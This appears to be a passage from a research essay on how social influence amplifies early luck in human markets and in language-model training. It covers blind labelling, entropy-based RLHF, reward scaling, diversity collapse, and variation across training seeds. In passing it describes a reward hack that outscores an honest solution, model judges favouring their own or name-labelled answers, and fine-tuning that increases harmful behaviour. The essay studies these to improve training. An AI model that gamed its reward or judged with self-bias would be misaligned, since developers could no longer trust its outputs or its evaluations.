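Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, have drawn lots between proposals that reviewers could not choose between. A partial lottery makes the role of chance explicit, but the winner still gets the money and a better CV. The later gap between winners and losers would shrink only if losing a draw were less discouraging than losing on merit, or if later reviewers gave less weight to a grant won by lot. A funder could test this by following the winners and losers of its draws. Because the two groups would differ only by chance, the comparison would be cleaner than the Dutch one.

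### What people lose when counts disappear

Seeing what is popular can save people time and lead them to better choices. In the Music Lab's third experiment, visitors who saw download counts listened to fewer songs than those who did not (7.2 versus 8.1 on average) but downloaded slightly more (1.4 versus 1.2). They downloaded a larger share of the songs they heard (19% versus 14%) and rated them higher (2.70 versus 2.55 stars). The counts may have raised the ratings directly, but they probably also led people to songs they liked.

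This creates a conflict between individuals and the group. As Salganik and Watts describe it, a chart gives each person useful information, but the more people rely on it, the less others can learn from their choices. In Frey and van de Rijt's study, visible votes made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Favouring the individual may be reasonable in a music shop, but the case for hiding votes is stronger for a jury or a grant panel, which exists to reach a good collective decision.

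Hiding votes can also harm the group's decision. MS2Discovery's *The dark side of the vote* reports an experiment in which information about popular choices helped when a minority of voters was biased but hurt when a majority was. In simulations from *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, social influence could also improve a group's vote. Visible votes helped Frey and van de Rijt's groups of 100 on questions that most people got wrong alone, but made no difference in their online groups of 15. This benefit is hard to use because a designer seldom knows in advance which questions are misleading.

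Readers of long discussions have a more practical objection to hiding scores. In *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one user said it was crucial not to have to read everything. Others suggested hiding scores only for the first couple of hours, or on a few randomly chosen comments. Either approach would collect some independent votes while still giving most readers scores to guide them.

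The measures compare as follows:

| Lever | Evidence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ranking by popularity | Comparison of two Music Lab experiments | About two thirds less added inequality | Good songs take longer to find |
| Hide scores for up to a day | Matched Reddit communities, not randomised | More comments of low and high quality; little change in discussion patterns | Fewer comments with code |
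| Collect independent votes first | Laboratory experiment | 179 correct majorities out of 200, against 160 | Individuals vote less accurately without help |
| Estimate alone, then discuss | Laboratory experiment | More accurate individuals on 12 of 16 questions | Time, and agreement that can look like independent confirmation |
| Rank by estimated quality | Simulations | More downloads in total | Unreliable until enough people have tried each item |
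| Promote unknown items at random | Analysis and simulations | Better results over time with modest randomness | Some users see worse items |
| Give one small boost to each newcomer | Field experiments | Kickstarter projects with a later backer rose from 32% to 74%; much weaker for petitions | Less informative counts, and an opening for fake support |
| Tell applicants that they narrowly missed | Estimate from the Dutch grants | Up to 5 points off a 16-point gap | More applications to review |
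| Draw lots near the cut-off | Argument only | Admits the role of chance but leaves the winner's advantage | Ignores any small real differences in merit |

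## Applying the remedies to AI training, and testing them with repeated runs

Most measures that reduce amplification among people have a counterpart in language-model training, although a policy has no download count to hide. Developers can change what raters see, which problems the model is trained on, and how much a response gains from already being common.

| Measure in human markets | Counterpart in training | Measured effect |
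|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing other people's choices | Collect comparisons without model names, suggested labels or other raters' votes | On the labels, but not on models trained with them |
| Rank by downloads per listen | Divide a response's reward by how often the policy produces it | Models find more of the valid answers |
| Promote little-known items | Concentrate training on problems the model rarely solves | Models solve more problems in many attempts, slightly fewer in one |
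| Give newcomers a small boost | Make a rare good response more common before reinforcement learning | One small model learned a target line 99% of the time with a boost and 10% without |
| Average over several groups | Train several copies and compare them | Seldom tried |

Restarting from the initial model, auditing the reward and filtering the data can also help, as the goblin case and the experiments on successive models suggest.

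### Labels without names or earlier votes

Raters who compare two responses may know which model wrote each one. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's texts, labeled with the true model name, a false one or none. Gemini's preference for some of the texts rose from 11% to 51% when they were labeled as Claude's.

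People can be swayed too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material leaned towards the labels a language model suggested. Experts might resist better, but the study did not test them. It is safest for raters to record their own judgement before they see anyone else's, as this order worked for human groups.

Even a small effect matters if it recurs. In the earlier calculation with a weak KL penalty, a judge that favoured a habit 51% of the time could spread it from 5% to 89% of responses in ten rounds. If raters know which response comes from the newest model and favour it by the same margin, every habit peculiar to that model gets a similar advantage.

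Hiding names takes almost no effort, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to each of 200 medical questions, with and without names. Showing the names reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by about a tenth of a position. A developer who uses a model to judge its successors therefore also needs comparisons from people or unrelated models.

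### Reproducing a 70:30 preference

The usual KL penalty carries the reference model's habits into the new policy. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a bonus equal to minus the logarithm of each response's probability. Averaged over the policy's responses, this bonus is the entropy, so training maximises

Σᵢ *π*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − Σᵢ *π*ᵢ log *π*ᵢ

At the optimum, *r*ᵢ − log *π*ᵢ is the same for every response, by the same reasoning as for the KL penalty, so for two responses log(*π*₁/*π*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂. If 70% of people prefer the first, the reward model sets the reward difference at log(70/30), and the policy gives the two responses in the ratio 70:30.

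This result doesn't depend on the reference model. A model that started at 10:90 would also end at 70:30, whereas the KL penalty in the earlier example left it at 21:79. An accidental lead in the starting model can slow training but can't change the optimum.

Xiao and colleagues applied their rule only to responses that resemble natural language, to keep the entropy bonus from spreading probability over nonsense. In 2024 they tested it on two models, both small by current standards, and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the reward model's preferences. The divergence was 29% lower than with standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B (1.57 versus 2.23) and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B (0.68 versus 1.16).

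An exact match would have scored zero, so both models still differed considerably from the target. The test also assumes the reward model is correct, so it can't show whether the policy has copied a mistake in the reward.

### Keeping rare answers in reinforcement learning

Sinha and colleagues cancel the advantage that common responses have in policy-gradient training by dividing each outcome's reward by its share of the sampled group, much as dividing downloads by listens corrects a song chart. Suppose that a group of 16 responses contains two different correct solutions and eight failures. The total push on each is the number of responses times the difference between their reward and the group's average:

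| | Responses | Ordinary reward | Total push | Scaled reward | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 6 | 1 | +3 | 2.67 | +4 |
| Solution B | 2 | 1 | +1 | 8 | +12 |
| Failures | 8 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −16 |

Ordinary rewards push the common solution three times as hard as the rare one. Scaled rewards reverse that ratio, and the two pushes become equal only when the solutions are equally common.

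Sinha and colleagues tried this on problems for which they knew every valid answer. The share of valid answers that a model found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules about genetics. These figures are averages over five runs, and they don't measure how often the models gave wrong answers.

When rewards differ, the method settles on shares proportional to them. In the earlier example of a hack that earns 1 and an honest solution that earns 0.8, the honest solution would keep 44% of the probability instead of dying out. But any other solution that earned 0.8 would keep the same share, even if it earned less only because it was worse.

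Images and some other outputs never repeat exactly, so a correction has to count similar outputs instead of identical ones. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by the number of similar outputs nearby, giving closer ones more weight. In a navigation task with four equally good targets, GRPO went to only one of them, while the corrected version went to each between 24% and 26% of the time. The average reward fell by about a third, from 6.96 to 4.59, because the reward was highest at the exact centre of each target and the corrected policy spread out around it, though it still ended up near a target almost every time.

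GRPO's figures are averages over five runs, and the average for the same target was 100%. This suggests that the policy narrowed in the same direction in every run, and that the direction was not due to chance. A loss of variety within one model is therefore not enough to show that its habits are accidental.

Another approach is to change which problems the model practises on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one in eight chance of solving a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't improve this figure, but it can make the model's answers narrower. Their method trains only on problems that the model has just solved in at most three of eight attempts, and gives the most weight to those it never solved:

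| Test and model | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, before training | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, selective training | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, before training | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, selective training | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Accuracy on a single attempt falls by one or two points. The gain on AIME over the untrained model is only three more problems solved, out of 30. The measure also would not detect that a model had lost one of its two ways of solving a problem.

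Stopping training sooner takes even less compute. In Chen and colleagues' standard run, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average single-attempt success on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. With another training method, though, stopping after five passes lowered single-attempt success by two or three percentage points.

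A stronger KL penalty is a less attractive remedy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that the stronger penalty delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy much lower. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) instead rewarded responses for both their quality and how much they differed in meaning, and reports higher success rates in competition mathematics, both on a single attempt and over several.

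Such results depend on how variety is measured. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), one existing method tripled the variety of a model's correct answers to school mathematics problems when variety was measured by meaning, but nearly halved it when measured by wording. A developer who wants to preserve different solutions should count the distinct solutions the model produces.

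### One trained model is one history

A finished language model comes from a single training run, so its developers can't tell from that model alone whether another run would have produced the same tendencies.

The equivalent of the Music Lab's parallel worlds is to train several copies from the same starting model, with the same data and rewards, and change only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples and which responses the policy samples. At fixed points in training, researchers would give every copy the same prompts and count how often each behaviour appears. Here are invented results for four runs, with unpredictability (*U*) calculated separately for each behaviour:

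| Behaviour | Early share in runs 1 to 4 | Final share in runs 1 to 4 | Early *U* | Final *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions goblins | 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% | 4%, 10%, 22%, 40% | 3.3 points | 20 points |
| Opens with an apology | 12%, 8%, 14%, 10% | 58%, 60%, 62%, 60% | 3.3 points | 2 points |
| Uses bullet points | 4%, 10%, 16%, 22% | 11%, 10%, 9%, 10% | 10 points | 1 point |

The final shares for goblins differed by 6, 18, 36, 12, 30 and 18 points in the six possible pairs of runs, an average of 20. Small early differences grew sixfold, and the early and final shares correlated at 0.98, so training amplified early luck. Apologies became common in every run, which suggests the reward or the data as the cause. The early differences in bullet points disappeared, as they would under self-correction.

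A high correlation without growth in *U* would not be enough, since a Pólya urn would also produce a high correlation. Researchers also need to allow for sampling error, as the Music Lab did by splitting its independent listeners in half. With 400 responses per run, the measured rates for two models that both mention goblins exactly 10% of the time would typically differ by 1.7 percentage points.

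To find out whether an early lead causes a later one, researchers would have to create the lead themselves, as Salganik and Watts did when they reversed the song chart. They could use supervised fine-tuning to raise goblin mentions to 30% in one copy of the starting model, then run reinforcement learning on it with several seeds. Because fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, a control copy would get the same extra examples without the goblins. If both sets of runs ended at 19% on average, the artificial lead would have disappeared. If the control runs ended at 19% and the others at 70%, it would have grown.

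Even that would show lock-in only if goblins were the worse option. Raters could judge this independently by comparing answers that were identical except for the goblins, without knowing which model wrote them.

Geodesic proposes much the same experiment for language models. It suggests planting a trait that doesn't affect the reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins", and varying how common the trait is at the start. It also asks whether developers could discard runs that begin badly. Its simulations give a reason to run this experiment but can't replace it.

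### How much real runs differ

A model trained on random rewards can improve greatly by luck alone. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a partly finished OLMo 2 model 16 times on stored answers to arithmetic problems, with random rewards. The model started at 13.5% accuracy. One run ended at 80%, while the other 15 gained less than half a percentage point on average. Someone who had done only the lucky run could easily have thought that the method worked.

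When the same model produced fresh answers during training, four of eight runs with random rewards reached between 59% and 77.5%. Mao and colleagues suggest that random rewards sometimes reinforced useful behaviour the model could already produce. Results also varied across four runs with correct rewards, which started from an earlier version of the model at 2.5% and ended between 61.5% and 90.5%.

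Those figures concern accuracy, but seeds can also change how a model responds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, with different seeds, to reason in Greek. All three copies reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar length, but the share of responses that never gave the answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. The training examples probably determined the language but left how the responses ended more to chance. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested.

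Some changes are predictable in direction but not in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each combination of model and dataset. Harmful behaviour increased in every combination, but in the most variable case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Average accuracy can hide such variation. In *SD-Search* (2026), five reinforcement learning runs of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8% over seven tests, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Scores on individual tests varied more, and the experiment did not measure habits that leave the answer unchanged. A developer who repeats a run and gets the same benchmark score still needs to check whether the models behave the same way.

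### Fewer runs and smaller models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that it would take about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

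A habit that varies between 3% and 41% across runs is much easier to find. With one extra run, a developer could compare 200 behaviours and pick those that differ most for further testing. Two runs are much better than one, though they give little information about how variable any one behaviour is.

Developers could also repeat only the beginning of training. Ten copies trained for a tenth of the usual time would take about as much compute as one full run, and would show which behaviours diverge early. Developers would have to train some copies to the end to see whether the differences last.

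Another saving is to screen starting models before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) gave copies of a three-billion-parameter coding model between one and 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning. More fine-tuning raised initial accuracy from 15% to 19% but lowered entropy. Reinforcement learning then reversed the order. At its peak, the least fine-tuned copy had an 81% chance of solving a problem within ten attempts, compared with 48% for the most fine-tuned.

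The reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. The worst copy's success rate fell to 2% during training, and at that rate all eight responses in a group fail 85% of the time. Across 15 runs, initial entropy correlated with the later peak at 0.69. Aphale and Liu also propose stopping a run if its entropy has halved by step 150 of 400, which would save 62.5% of that run's computing.

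The screen is too crude to use alone. Its threshold flagged three of the five levels of fine-tuning as risky, including the one that performed best after reinforcement learning in a larger test. Artificially raising the entropy of the worst copy made its later peak even lower, and a small KL penalty didn't help either. A larger model from another family showed no reversal. Low entropy can be a sign that a model has too little variety to learn from, but entropy can't be used to predict which habit will become dominant.

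Stopping bad runs early also creates a problem for the repeated-run test. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ends runs after a sustained fall in test scores, though researchers have evaluated its savings only in simulation. A developer who compared only the surviving runs might underestimate how much results vary between runs, so the record should include how the stopped runs behaved.

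Small models make dozens of full runs practical, but they may exaggerate the role of luck. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared copies of models trained from scratch with different seeds. The copies first became more alike and then diverged. Larger models later grew more alike again, but smaller ones did not. Rare words and words with concrete content converged less reliably than common grammatical words, so habits like the goblins are particularly worth watching for.

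Zhang and colleagues cite small models built to reproduce particular failures of larger ones, but warn that the match may not hold for a different design, task or reward. Small models are therefore better suited to comparing training methods, such as by testing whether scaled rewards stop a planted habit from growing. To estimate how much luck affects a large model, a developer would still need to train that model at least a few times.
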